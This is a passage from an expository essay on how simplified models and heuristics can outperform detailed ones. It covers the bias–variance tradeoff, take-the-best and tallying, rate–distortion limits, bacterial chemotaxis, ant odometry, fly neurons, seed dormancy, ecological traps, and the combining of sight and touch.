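Simplifying a model can improve it when data are scarce, although Simon assumed that simplifying loses something. Suppose bushes on the north side of a hill carry 48 berries on average and those on the south side 52, with a standard deviation of 10 on each side. A forager has counted the berries on five bushes from each side. It can estimate the two averages separately, or it can assume, falsely, that the sides are the same and use the average of all ten bushes for both.

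Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use a standard formula from statistics to explain how a false model can win:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

The error is the average squared distance between prediction and truth. An agent's estimate depends on the sample it happens to draw. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average estimate across all possible samples, and variance measures how much the estimates differ from sample to sample. Noise is variation in the outcome that no model could remove.

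The separate estimates are unbiased, and each has a variance of 10²/5 = 20. The pooled estimate centres on 50, which is off by 2 for either side, so its squared bias is 4. But it uses twice as many bushes, so its variance is only 10²/10 = 10. Its total error is therefore 14, compared with 20 for each separate estimate. If the forager wants to predict the next bush rather than the average, noise adds 100 to both errors, making them 114 and 120.

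With 20 bushes from each side, the separate estimates have an error of 5 and the pooled estimate has an error of 6.5 (4 from bias and 2.5 from variance), so the true model now predicts better. It starts to do so at 13 bushes a side. More data reduce variance but not the bias of the pooled estimate, so a forager that keeps counting will eventually predict better by treating the sides as different.

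Whether the false model is better also depends on the forager's task. If the forager has to choose which side to forage on, the pooled estimate doesn't help because it is the same for both sides, and a random choice is right half the time. If the berry counts follow a bell curve, separate estimates from five bushes a side pick the richer side about 74 percent of the time, even though each is less accurate than the pooled estimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the formula that adds squared bias to variance holds for squared error. If every wrong answer is equally bad, however far from the truth, bias and variance combine by multiplication.

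A more complicated model can fit past data better but predict new data worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. A polynomial's degree limits how often its curve can bend. Polynomials of higher degree fitted the 30 days better, but those of degree 4 best predicted the temperatures on other days. Polynomials above degree 4 overfitted, meaning they followed accidents of the sample, such as a warm day in a cold week.

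They also made up a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A curve of degree 10 can match it exactly, but a curve of degree 2 can't, however much data there is. When both were fitted to 30 noisy observations, the curve of degree 2 still predicted better.

### Tallying and take-the-best

Psychologists have tested whether simple rules of thumb benefit from this effect. Suppose someone has to judge which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, using cues such as their writing scores. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weights each cue using past data and adds up the results. Tallying weights all cues equally and picks the school for which more cues suggest a higher dropout rate.

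Another rule, take-the-best, uses one cue at a time. It ranks cues by validity, which is how often a cue was right in past comparisons where it favored one option. It then goes down the list and stops at the first cue on which the two options differ. Suppose the question is which of two cities is larger, and the cues in order are being the capital, having a team in the top football league and having a university. If neither city is the capital and only one has a team, take-the-best picks the city with the team without checking for a university.

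In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the methods on 20 sets of real data, fitting each method to half of the data and testing it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, with 77 percent of comparisons right, against 75 percent for take-the-best and 73 for tallying. On the new half regression did worst, with 68 percent right, against 71 percent for take-the-best and 69 for tallying. Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences of experienced decision theorists to predict the result. They typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win.

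Heuristics are more accurate by only a small margin, but saving effort can't by itself explain why they are more accurate at all. If saving effort were their only advantage, they should be slightly less accurate than methods that use all the information.

Regression is also a weak benchmark when data are few, so Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods on the city problem. Take-the-best was at least as accurate as the others when the training sample contained up to 40 percent of the cities, but less accurate with larger samples. However, Chater and colleagues also tested the methods on the training cities, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 with only new cities in the test, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size.

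Gigerenzer and Brighton attributed take-the-best's advantage to lower variance. City cues overlap; for example, capitals tend to have universities. The more flexible methods try to estimate these overlaps, while take-the-best ignores them. A version of take-the-best that re-ranks the remaining cues to account for those already used fits past data better, but it predicted about as badly as the flexible methods on the city problem.

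Ignoring overlaps between cues can also make predictions worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which take-the-best had no bias. It predicted better than the re-ranking version when every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible, and worse when the cues were unrelated to each other. Variance explained both results. Knowing whether a heuristic could give the right answers with unlimited data is therefore not enough to tell how well it will predict.

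In some environments take-the-best can stop early and still be as accurate as a weighted sum that uses the true weights. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first. But with three cues weighted 4, 3 and 2, the second and third together can outweigh the first, and take-the-best will sometimes be wrong when the weighted sum is right.

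Simple rules can also match or beat complex models in business. Managers often treat customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months, and in one study this rule identified inactive customers better than a statistical model that used more information. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 optimising methods for investing with a rule that splits money equally among the available funds. The optimising methods estimated their settings from ten years of share prices, but the equal split needed no past data. Across seven investment problems, none of the optimising methods consistently earned more than the equal split.

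### A heuristic as a very strong prior

Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that minds would gain nothing from more complex strategies in such cases, even if complexity took no time or effort. The berry-picking example suggests a reply. Instead of choosing between one average and two, the forager can start from the pooled average and move its estimates part of the way towards the separate ones.

| Bushes counted on each side | Separate averages | One pooled average | Best mixture |
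|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

With five bushes a side, moving 29 percent of the way gives the lowest error, and with 20 bushes, moving 62 percent does. The mixture also keeps the two estimates in the same order as the separate averages, so the forager picks the richer side just as often.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, make this reply in general form. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights of the cues to minimise

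squared errors on past data + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ pulls every weight towards zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that the true weights are small, and a larger θ means a stronger prior.

Parpart and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows which way each cue points, for example that a higher place in the league never makes a team less likely to win. Their prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, with all the probability on the correct side of zero and a width η (eta). As η shrinks, past data have less effect, and each weight approaches the average of its prior, √(2/π) × η, or about 0.8η. The weights are then tiny but equal, and since only the sign of the total matters when choosing between two options, the agent decides exactly as if it were tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses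 the overlaps between cues, also yields take-the-best when that suppression is taken to its extreme.

Tallying is therefore what a Bayesian would do if they were certain, before seeing any data, that all cues are equally informative. Parpart and colleagues ran the first model on the same 20 sets of data with priors of every strength. With a prior of medium strength, the model predicted better than tallying on all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. Ordinary regression also did better than tallying, because in these tests it was given the direction of each cue and couldn't get that wrong.

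They also found that a heuristic can lose its advantage as data accumulate. In a test on house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost with 100. They conclude that an agent never does best by throwing information away, provided that it combines the information with a suitable prior and computing takes no time or other resources.

For these data, the reply refutes the claim that more processing would gain nothing. It also explains why heuristics beat regression, which has no prior and so gives too much weight to a small sample. But an agent needs to know how strong its prior should be. The forager's best mixture of 29 percent depends on the true difference between the sides, 4 berries, which the forager doesn't know. If computing takes time and food, a rule that gets most of the benefit from 2.4 cues may still be better. *Robust priors for regularized regression*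 (2022) combines the two approaches by pulling the weights of a regression towards those of a heuristic instead of towards zero, so the heuristic supplies a first guess that the data can correct.

### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

A fielder would need to know a ball's speed, angle and spin, the wind and the air resistance to predict where it will land. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the gaze heuristic, a rule that uses none of these. When the ball is already high, the fielder looks at it, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant.

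Let h be the height of the ball above the player's eyes and d his distance from the point directly below it. The tangent of his gaze angle is h/d. If h/d stays constant while h falls to zero, d must also fall to zero, so the player and the ball arrive at the same place at the same time. With a gaze of 45 degrees, he is 20 metres from the point below the ball when it is 20 metres up, and one metre from it when the ball is one metre up. A gust of wind changes where he has to run, but keeping the angle constant still takes him there.

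For a ball that is still rising, the player keeps its image rising at a steady rate. The mathematics explains why. Without air resistance, a ball with horizontal speed u that stays in the air for T seconds is at height ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone standing at the landing point is then u(T − t) away from the point below the ball. Dividing the height by the distance gives

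tangent of the angle = gt/(2u),

which grows by the same amount every second. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front of him.

The rule doesn't calculate the ball's path, but it depends on gravity pulling steadily downwards. In a space station a thrown ball would travel in a straight line, and a player who kept its image rising at a steady rate would move backwards alongside it without ever catching it. Like the controller that cancels a constant draught, the player uses a rule with the general law built in, and he adjusts to the details of each ball's flight by correcting the errors he sees.

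The gaze heuristic still uses a model, but not a detailed one. The player's sense of the angle varies with the ball and guides his running, which makes it a model in the broad sense of the word. It accurately represents whether the angle is growing or shrinking but doesn't represent where the ball will land, so the player can use it to catch the ball but not to tell a teammate where to stand.

Some heuristics even yield accurate measurements. To judge the size of a possible nest in a rock crack, an ant runs around inside for a fixed time, leaving a scent trail. It then comes back and counts how often its new path crosses the trail. In a crack with half the area, the paths should cross twice as often. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study in which they crossed 1.96 times as often.

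Tallying and take-the-best rely on built-in facts too, since someone must specify which cues matter and whether each counts for or against the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the psychologist Robin Dawes predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. The rule was right about 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones. It has no estimated weights, but someone had to know that both frequencies mattered and that fights count against happiness. Dawes thought that choosing the cues was the part that needed human judgement.

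*Cognitive success* (2014) gives a general reason why some such fact is always necessary. No method of learning from experience is reliable in every possible world, so any method that works must suit the world it is used in. Selection or learning has to produce that fit, and it can be lost. For example, if a firm switched from selling shoes to mattresses, the nine-month rule would misjudge most of its customers. A simple rule is therefore compatible with the claim that survival requires some truth about the environment, but much of that truth may be in how the rule is built rather than in what the animal believes.

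### How many bits are worth having

If an agent can't keep every detail, it needs some way of deciding what to leave out. Rate–distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded, gives the fewest bits of information that an agent must keep to hold its average error below a chosen level. The designer chooses what counts as error. For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and with squared error as the measure, the fewest bits per observation for an average error of D are

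R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D).

When the standard deviation is 10, an agent that keeps no information has a mean squared error of 100. One bit can reduce it to 25 at best, two bits to 6.25 and three to about 1.6. Each additional bit removes three quarters of the remaining error, so it reduces the error by less than the previous bit did.

Suppose the agent loses one unit of food for each unit of squared error and five for each bit it uses. Its total loss is then 100 with no bits, 30 with one, 16.25 with two, 16.56 with three and 20.4 with four. The agent does best with two bits and a squared error of 6.25, and selection would favour it over a more accurate rival. Economists have a related theory about people's attention, called rational inattention.

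If error is measured by regret, the theory implies that the agent should keep different information. The forager whose safe patch always yields 4 can avoid regret by remembering one bit about the risky patch, which is whether it is the better choice. Measured by squared error, an estimate based on one bit would be poor. The forager drops the details that don't affect its choice, as do Dalla Riva's animals that have few percepts.

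Rate–distortion theory counts bits but not the steps of a computation. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths account for these steps in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They call a procedure resource-rational if no other procedure that a given brain could run has a higher average payoff after subtracting the time and effort required.

For example, suppose an animal remembers many past visits to two patches, and the left patch was richer on 70 percent of days. It can't go through all its memories, so it recalls a few days at random and follows the majority. With one memory it picks the richer patch 58 percent of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three memories it is right 61 percent of the time, and with perfect knowledge 70 percent. If a right choice is worth 10 units of food and each memory takes effort worth a quarter of a unit, one memory yields a net average of 5.55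 units and three yield 5.39. On these assumptions the animal can't do better than recall one day, though it chooses the poorer patch 42 percent of the time and might look irrational to an observer. If a right choice is worth 100 units, it should recall more.

Simon's objection to optimising applies here too, since finding the best procedure is usually harder than solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths don't need the animal to find it, because evolution and learning can improve a procedure by trial and error. A more practical worry is that researchers can choose how heavily to penalise the use of time and memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when behaviour disagrees with this kind of analysis, one traditional response is to change the description of the problem. If psychologists set the penalty for storing a memory only after watching the animal, almost any behaviour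 could look optimal, so they have to measure the penalty separately or use it to predict new behaviour.

### Models that are right only about value

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Christopher Grimm and colleagues work out which details a planning agent's model can omit. In reinforcement learning, as in the simulation lemma, an agent judges an action by its immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same sum for every plan and every way of valuing states that the agent considers, even if it predicts different states.

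Suppose an animal that goes to the river finds plenty of food on 20 percent of days, some on 60 percent and none on 20 percent, and that these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. The average value is 5. A model in which the animal always finds some food also gives 5. This model is wrong on about four days in ten, but an animal that cares only about average food can plan with it perfectly.

Suppose the animal also needs salt, and the same three kinds of day yield salt worth 0, 2 and 10. The true average is 3.2, but the false model predicts 2. To get both averages right, a model must assign the three kinds of day probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as an agent considers more plans and more ways of valuing states, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left.

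This agrees with the results on frogs with several needs and robots with many goals. Grimm and colleagues connect the principle with programs such as MuZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and video games. MuZero's model is trained to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves, but not to reproduce the board.

### Planning with part of a maze

People may simplify a problem afresh each time they plan. Mark Ho and colleagues tested this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022). Participants moved a marker from start to goal through on-screen mazes, each with several obstacles. Afterwards they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and some experiments also tested their memory of where the obstacles were.

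Ho and colleagues compared the answers with a model in which a planner includes only some of the obstacles. The value of including a particular set is

performance of the resulting plan in the real maze − number of obstacles included.

Suppose a wall blocks the direct route, and a planner who overlooks it walks six extra steps. Including the wall saves those steps and takes one unit of effort, so the planner should include it. The planner should leave out a block in a far corner that no sensible route would touch, because including it saves nothing. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included, and remembered them better. An obstacle's distance from the route did not fully explain this.

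The planner's model of the maze systematically omits some obstacles, showing open floor in their place. The plan still works because the omitted obstacles wouldn't change it. If the goal moved to the far corner, a plan based on the same model would run into an obstacle.

The theory doesn't explain how people know which obstacles to ignore before they have planned. With eight obstacles there are 256 possible sets, and comparing them all would take much more work than planning once with the full maze. Visual attention may be part of the answer. Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming report in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2025) that people's awareness of obstacles depended on how close together the obstacles were, as if attention worked like a spotlight. People found it easier to form a useful simplified picture when the relevant obstacles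 lay on the same side of the maze. This suggests that people only approximate the best set of details, and that they include some useless ones because they are next to useful ones.

The limits on imagination may be very tight. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman had people watch objects begin to move, continue the motion in their minds, and indicate when each object would reach a certain point. The results were consistent with people being able to move only one imagined object at a time. If so, someone predicting how several things will move at once would have to imagine them in turn or leave most of them out, even if they understood perfectly how each one moves.

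## How closely organisms track their surroundings

For a few organisms much simpler than people, biologists have measured how much information the organism receives about its surroundings, and compared that with how well it behaves and with what physics would allow. The best-studied case is a bacterium that can barely tell whether it is swimming towards food but still reaches it.

### Swimming uphill on a hundredth of a bit

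*Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that point it in a random direction. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a moment ago, because it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. If the concentration is rising, it tends to run for longer before it tumbles, a behavior called chemotaxis.

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much a cell learns in this way. They held hundreds of cells still and repeatedly raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10 percent. Using fluorescent proteins, they tracked how the enzyme that controls tumbling responded, and how much its activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed the same. From these measurements, they calculated that a cell in a shallow gradient gets about 0.01 bits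 of information per second.

A cell would need one bit of information per run to be certain whether it was moving up or down a gradient. A yes-or-no signal that carries 0.01 bits is right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Mattingly and colleagues then used rate–distortion theory to calculate the maximum speed at which any cell swimming in runs and tumbles could climb a gradient with so little information. At 0.01 bits per second, the limit is about 6 percent of the cell's swimming speed. The *E. coli* they tracked in real gradients climbed at about 66 percent of that limit, so the cells make good use of the little information they get.

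### How much better a bacterium could do

In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that even a perfect sensor would give imprecise readings, because molecules reach a bacterium at random. When an attractant is at a concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 of its molecules reach the bacterium's sensor each second. If the bacterium swims 20 micrometres straight up a gradient about a centimetre long, the concentration rises by 0.2 percent. That adds about 240 molecules a second, but chance alone typically changes a one-second count by about 350. Berg and Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this physical limit on accuracy.

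In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) report that a typical *E. coli* cell in a shallow chemical gradient captures only about 1 percent of the information in the molecules that reach it. Most of the noise comes from the cell's own chemistry. In steeper gradients the share rises to about 10 percent, because a perfect sensor has less of an advantage when the signal is that strong. *Nature Physics* published the work in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

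The speed limit rises only with the square root of the information rate, so a cell with a hundred times the information could climb at most ten times as fast. Endres (2026) reports in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on the work, that a simulated cell using all the information at its surface climbed only a few times faster than a realistic one.

Endres argues in a second paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), that the way *E. coli* moves protects it from its own noise. Suppose a cell's runs should last 1.1 seconds going up a chemical gradient and 0.9 seconds going down, but noise randomly adds or removes 0.3 seconds. The averages are still 1.1 and 0.9, so the cell climbs as fast as it would without the noise. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is larger and slower, and seems to estimate the gradient's direction and then head that way. If its estimate is 60 degrees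 off, it makes only half the progress. A later error of 60 degrees to the other side also halves its progress, so the errors don't cancel. In experiments, its performance depends on how clear the signal is.

The cancellation holds only when the gradient is shallow and the noise is independent of the signal. It also doesn't explain why the ideal cell in the simulations was faster. Perhaps a cell with a cleaner signal can respond more strongly to it without its runs becoming erratic.

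It is unclear why natural selection has left so much noise in place. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that the sensors may have to work over a huge range of concentrations and detect many substances, that cells may also need to stay near a peak once they find it, or that a better sensor may use too much energy. If some mutants sense more accurately, that would suggest the cause is energy use or competing tasks rather than an unavoidable limit. The sensors may also have to trade sensitivity against speed. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026) reports that they operate near a critical point, where they can amplify weak signals strongly and still respond quickly.

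### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* have a much better model of the way home. An ant may wander more than 100 metres in search of food and then walk straight back to its nest. It does this by adding up the direction and length of each part of its route. It gets directions from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they caught the ants, lengthened the legs of some by gluing on pig bristles, cut the legs of others short, and put them in a longer channel to walk home. An ant starts to run back and forth when it thinks it has reached its nest, so the researchers could see how far it believed it had to go.

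| Ants | Distance at which they searched, legs changed at the feeder | Distance on a later trip, same legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal legs | 10.20 m | |
| Short stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants with normal legs misjudged the distance home by only 2 percent. Ants put on stilts before the walk home overshot by half, because they took about as many strides as on the way out and each stride was longer. Ants on stumps stopped far too soon. According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, the ants' odometer takes account of the length of each stride, which changes with speed and load, as well as the number of strides; evidently it did not adjust for the length the stilts added.

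On the later trip, when the ants walked both ways on stilts, they searched in nearly the right place, although their strides were still abnormally long. An ant can find its nest with a biased sense of distance as long as the bias is the same on the way out and the way back, because the errors then cancel out.

### Fly neurons and common contrasts

Ants show that a model can be precise about the one quantity a task requires. Researchers studying flies have asked how a single nerve cell should divide up a quantity when it can produce only a limited number of distinguishable responses. The cell conveys the most information if it uses every response equally often. A cell with four response levels can convey two bits if it uses each level a quarter of the time. If most contrasts in the fly's surroundings are mild, and the cell spaces its levels evenly, it might use the two middle levels 45 percent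 of the time each and the outer two 5 percent each, which would convey about 1.5 bits.

Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, measured how often different contrasts occur in places where flies live, such as vegetation beside a lake. He then recorded how cells that receive signals from the fly's photoreceptors respond to changes in contrast. The response curve closely matched the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts, which means the cells use each of their response levels about equally often. The curve is steep for common contrasts and flat for rare ones, so a cell can distinguish common contrasts that differ only slightly but tends to respond similarly to different rare ones.

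*Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) credits Horace Barlow with proposing around 1960 that sensory systems encode their natural stimuli efficiently. Later recordings from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in flies, support this idea. *Timing and Counting Precision in the Blowfly Visual System* reports that H1 used about half of its capacity to carry information when researchers moved a fly around outdoors. The paper also compares H1's reliability with the limit set by noise in the photoreceptors, and concludes that the fly's brain uses the available information efficiently. *E. coli*, by contrast, wastes far more of the information that reaches its surface.

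The match Laughlin found is good evidence that something has tuned the fly's eye to its surroundings, but not that the eye is accurate where accuracy matters most. The rule he tested gives the most response levels to the most frequent contrasts, but a rare contrast might be the shadow of a bird. A cell tuned to payoffs would reserve more levels for such contrasts. However, the cell he studied passes signals to many others, and a stage that serves many tasks may do best to preserve as much information as it can.

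### Seeds that wait

Plants also have to act on the odds of a good year. In a desert, a seed that germinates before a dry spell dies, while one that stays in the soil may survive to germinate in a later year. The share of seeds that germinate each year can therefore be seen as a lineage's bet on the weather, much like its mix of wet and dry types.

Suppose half of all years are good. A seed that germinates leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 80 percent of dormant seeds survive to the next year. The lineage then grows fastest in the long run, by about 47 percent a year, if 46 percent of its seeds germinate each year. If only 20 percent germinate, growth falls to about 30 percent a year. If all the seeds germinate, the lineage dies out in the first bad year.

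In 2014 Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable compared such predictions with decades of records of 12 annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. Delaying germination was a successful hedge for all 12 species, but their models predicted the observed germination fractions well only when the models included crowding among seedlings. The population in the example above cannot keep growing at 47 percent a year, because each seedling leaves fewer seeds as the ground fills up. Once the yield of a good year has fallen from 10 seeds to 4, the best share to germinate is 37.5 percent. The population then doubles in good years, halves in bad ones and stays level in the long run.

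The theory fits the Californian wildflower *Clarkia xantiana* much less well. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, followed 20 populations for 15 years and buried bags of seeds to measure germination and survival. Delaying germination increased long-run growth in only 7 of the 20. The optimal germination fractions were two to five times as high as the observed ones, and populations that faced greater risks did not hold back more of their seeds.

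Siegmund and colleagues used a model without crowding, the kind that also failed for the Sonoran plants. Such models tend to overestimate the best fraction, so crowding may explain part of the gap, but its effect would have to be much larger than in the example, where it lowers the best fraction by less than a fifth. Crowding also doesn't obviously explain why germination was unrelated to risk. For now, the evidence that plants' germination fractions reflect the true odds is good for one desert community and poor for *Clarkia*.

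In *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, Gremer, Kimball and Venable distinguish hedging from predictive germination, in which seeds germinate at times that favour later growth. Some plants may combine hedging with predictive germination.

A plant species may decline when its surroundings get worse, even if it adjusts its germination strategy perfectly. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes a study in which William Cuello and colleagues used 30 years of data on ten Sonoran species to predict their numbers under a drier climate. In some versions of the model, each species switched immediately to the best germination strategy for the new rainfall. All the species still became less abundant, and switching helped them only slightly. Higher survival among dormant seeds often helped more.

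### Frogs, beetles and mayflies

Other animals make errors that look absurd to a human observer. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded signals from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. One kind of fibre fired when a small dark object moved into its part of the visual field. It stayed silent when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, but fired strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph.

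A frog leaps at any small thing that moves like an insect. This is a good way to find flies, but the frog will starve among dead ones because they don't move.

In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported seeing males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with discarded beer bottles beside a road. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's dimpled wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted males. They saw a total of six males on bottles. The beetles stayed until someone removed them, and one kept trying to mate while ants attacked it. A wine bottle in a different shade of brown attracted no males.

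Mayflies have to lay their eggs in water. In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics investigated why large numbers of them were laying on dry roads in Hungary, where the eggs dry out and die. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning it vibrates mostly from side to side, and mayflies use this to find water. Dry asphalt polarises light the same way, sometimes more strongly than the water nearby. In the researchers' tests, shiny black plastic, which polarises light strongly, attracted the mayflies, while shiny white plastic did not.

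### When a cue stops working

All three animals use a simple cue that was almost always reliable where their ancestors lived. Small dark moving objects near a pond were mostly insects. Large, brown, shiny, dimpled objects on the ground were mostly female beetles. Surfaces that polarised light horizontally were mostly water. People then added roads, bottles and pellets on threads. The animals still detect the same properties, but these are no longer reliable signs of food, mates or water.

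In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior has changed while the likelihood has stayed the same. Suppose that 99 of every 100 strongly polarising surfaces in a valley were once water, and that new roads have reduced this to 70. If a mayfly lays her eggs on the first such surface she meets, her chance of losing them rises from 1 to 30 percent.

The damage can be much worse if she looks for the strongest signal, because she will then choose a road that polarises light more strongly than the river whenever she can see both, even if it is the only road for miles. Ecologists call such a place an ecological trap, a habitat that animals prefer even though they do worse there than in other available habitats. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto explained in 2006 that a trap can arise when a poor habitat becomes more attractive, an attractive habitat becomes poorer, or both. They also found that few studies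 had shown both the preference and the lower fitness. The observations of the six beetles, for example, show that males prefer bottles to nothing, but not whether the bottles reduced the number of offspring in the population.

How quickly an animal escapes a trap depends on whether its mistakes affect what it does next. An ant on stilts gets its distances right again after one outward trip. A mayfly lays her eggs once and dies soon after, so she can't learn from laying them in the wrong place. Only selection can change where mayflies prefer to lay, and a local population may die out before it does. People can sometimes remove the trap. Solar panels also attract insects looking for water, and Horváth and colleagues found in 2010 that dividing the panels with white lines made them much less attractive.

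### What the mistakes are evidence of

Hoffman illustrates interface theory with the jewel beetle, whose males mistake bottles for females. He argues that a male could not make this mistake if it saw females as they are. Instead, natural selection gave males a simple rule for recognizing females, which worked until people discarded bottles where the beetles live.

Those who think perception tracks reality can argue that the male beetle perceived the bottle correctly, since it really was brown, shiny and bumpy. His mistake was to treat these properties as a sign of a female, which they had been for as long as his species had existed. People notice the error because males usually find females.

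Philosophers disagree about what the signal in a frog's optic nerve means. On Millikan's view, it means something like "frog food", because it helped the frog's ancestors by leading them to food. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore misrepresents it. Karen Neander argued that the signal means "small, dark and moving", in which case the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Recordings from the optic nerve can't settle this, because both accounts predict the same signals.

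Resolution is easier to agree on. The frog's fibre can't distinguish a fly from a pellet, but for most of their history frogs didn't need to, because they rarely met pellets. Dalla Riva's standard of ecological veridicality depends on the world as well as the tasks, so the frog's vision met it in the pond but fails it in the laboratory. The failures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that selection gives animals a detailed picture that would serve them anywhere, but only weak evidence against the idea that animals track what mattered to their ancestors.

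These mistakes and successes can't be used to estimate how often animals in general are wrong, because neither group is a fair sample. People notice thousands of eggs on a road but not the much larger number laid in water. Biologists choose ants to study navigation because ants are already known to be good at it.

### The energy in a bit

A mayfly could avoid laying her eggs on roads by checking a second property, such as wetness, but the extra sense would use energy even when it didn't change where she laid them.

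In 1998, Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated how much energy a blowfly's eye uses to transmit information, measured in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. Passing one bit across a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, takes about 10,000 molecules. Sending a bit as an electrical signal in a photoreceptor or the next cell along takes one million to ten million.

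Precision is especially energy-intensive because random errors average out slowly. To halve the error in a noisy signal, a nervous system has to average four times as many independent signals, which takes about four times the energy if each uses the same amount. Halving the error adds only about one bit of information, so a cell that already sends a precise signal must use much more energy to send a slightly better one.

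In 2007, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin compared photoreceptors from four species of fly. In bright light, each photoreceptor sent about 200 bits a second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and about 1,000 in a large flesh fly. The faster cells used more energy, both in total and per bit. A photoreceptor also uses about a fifth of its maximum energy in complete darkness to stay ready to respond, so a fly with better eyes than it needs wastes energy day and night.

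Selection can remove a sense that no longer helps. Some populations of the Mexican cavefish have lived in darkness so long that they have lost their eyes. In 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues estimated that eyes and the brain regions that serve them account for about 15 percent of the resting energy use of a one-gram fish, and about 5 percent in a larger one. In a cave with little food, a blind fish could save that energy and lose nothing. The estimate doesn't prove that the eyes disappeared because losing them saved energy, since harmful mutations also accumulate in unused organs.

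The same reasoning may explain why mayflies don't check whether a surface is wet. When almost every strongly polarising surface was water, a second test would have used energy in every generation and saved hardly any eggs. It would have become useful only when people built roads, which also polarise light strongly.

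## How closely human perception and intuition track the world

Psychologists can compare what people say they see and expect with the facts. Some of these answers are about as accurate as the evidence allows, but others are wrong in the same direction in almost everyone.

### Combining sight and touch

Someone who looks at a ridge while holding it between finger and thumb has two estimates of its height. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each by one over its variance. With σ_V² for the variance of sight and σ_H² for that of touch,

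weight on sight = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²).

Suppose the ridge looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, with a standard deviation of 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. Sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, so the combined estimate is 56.8 mm. Its standard deviation is 1.8 mm, slightly lower than the 2 mm for sight alone.

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people weight sight and touch by their reliability. Four people looked at an image of a ridge while two robotic devices simulated its feel against a finger and thumb. The smallest height difference they could reliably detect was about 8.5 percent by touch alone and 4 percent by sight alone, rising to 20 percent when the researchers added a lot of visual noise. If people weight each sense in inverse proportion to its variance, that noise should lower the weight on sight from about 82 percent to about 15 percent. Ernst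 and Banks then presented ridges that looked up to 6 mm taller or shorter than they felt. The weights people used were close to the predicted ones, and people were more precise with both senses than with either alone.

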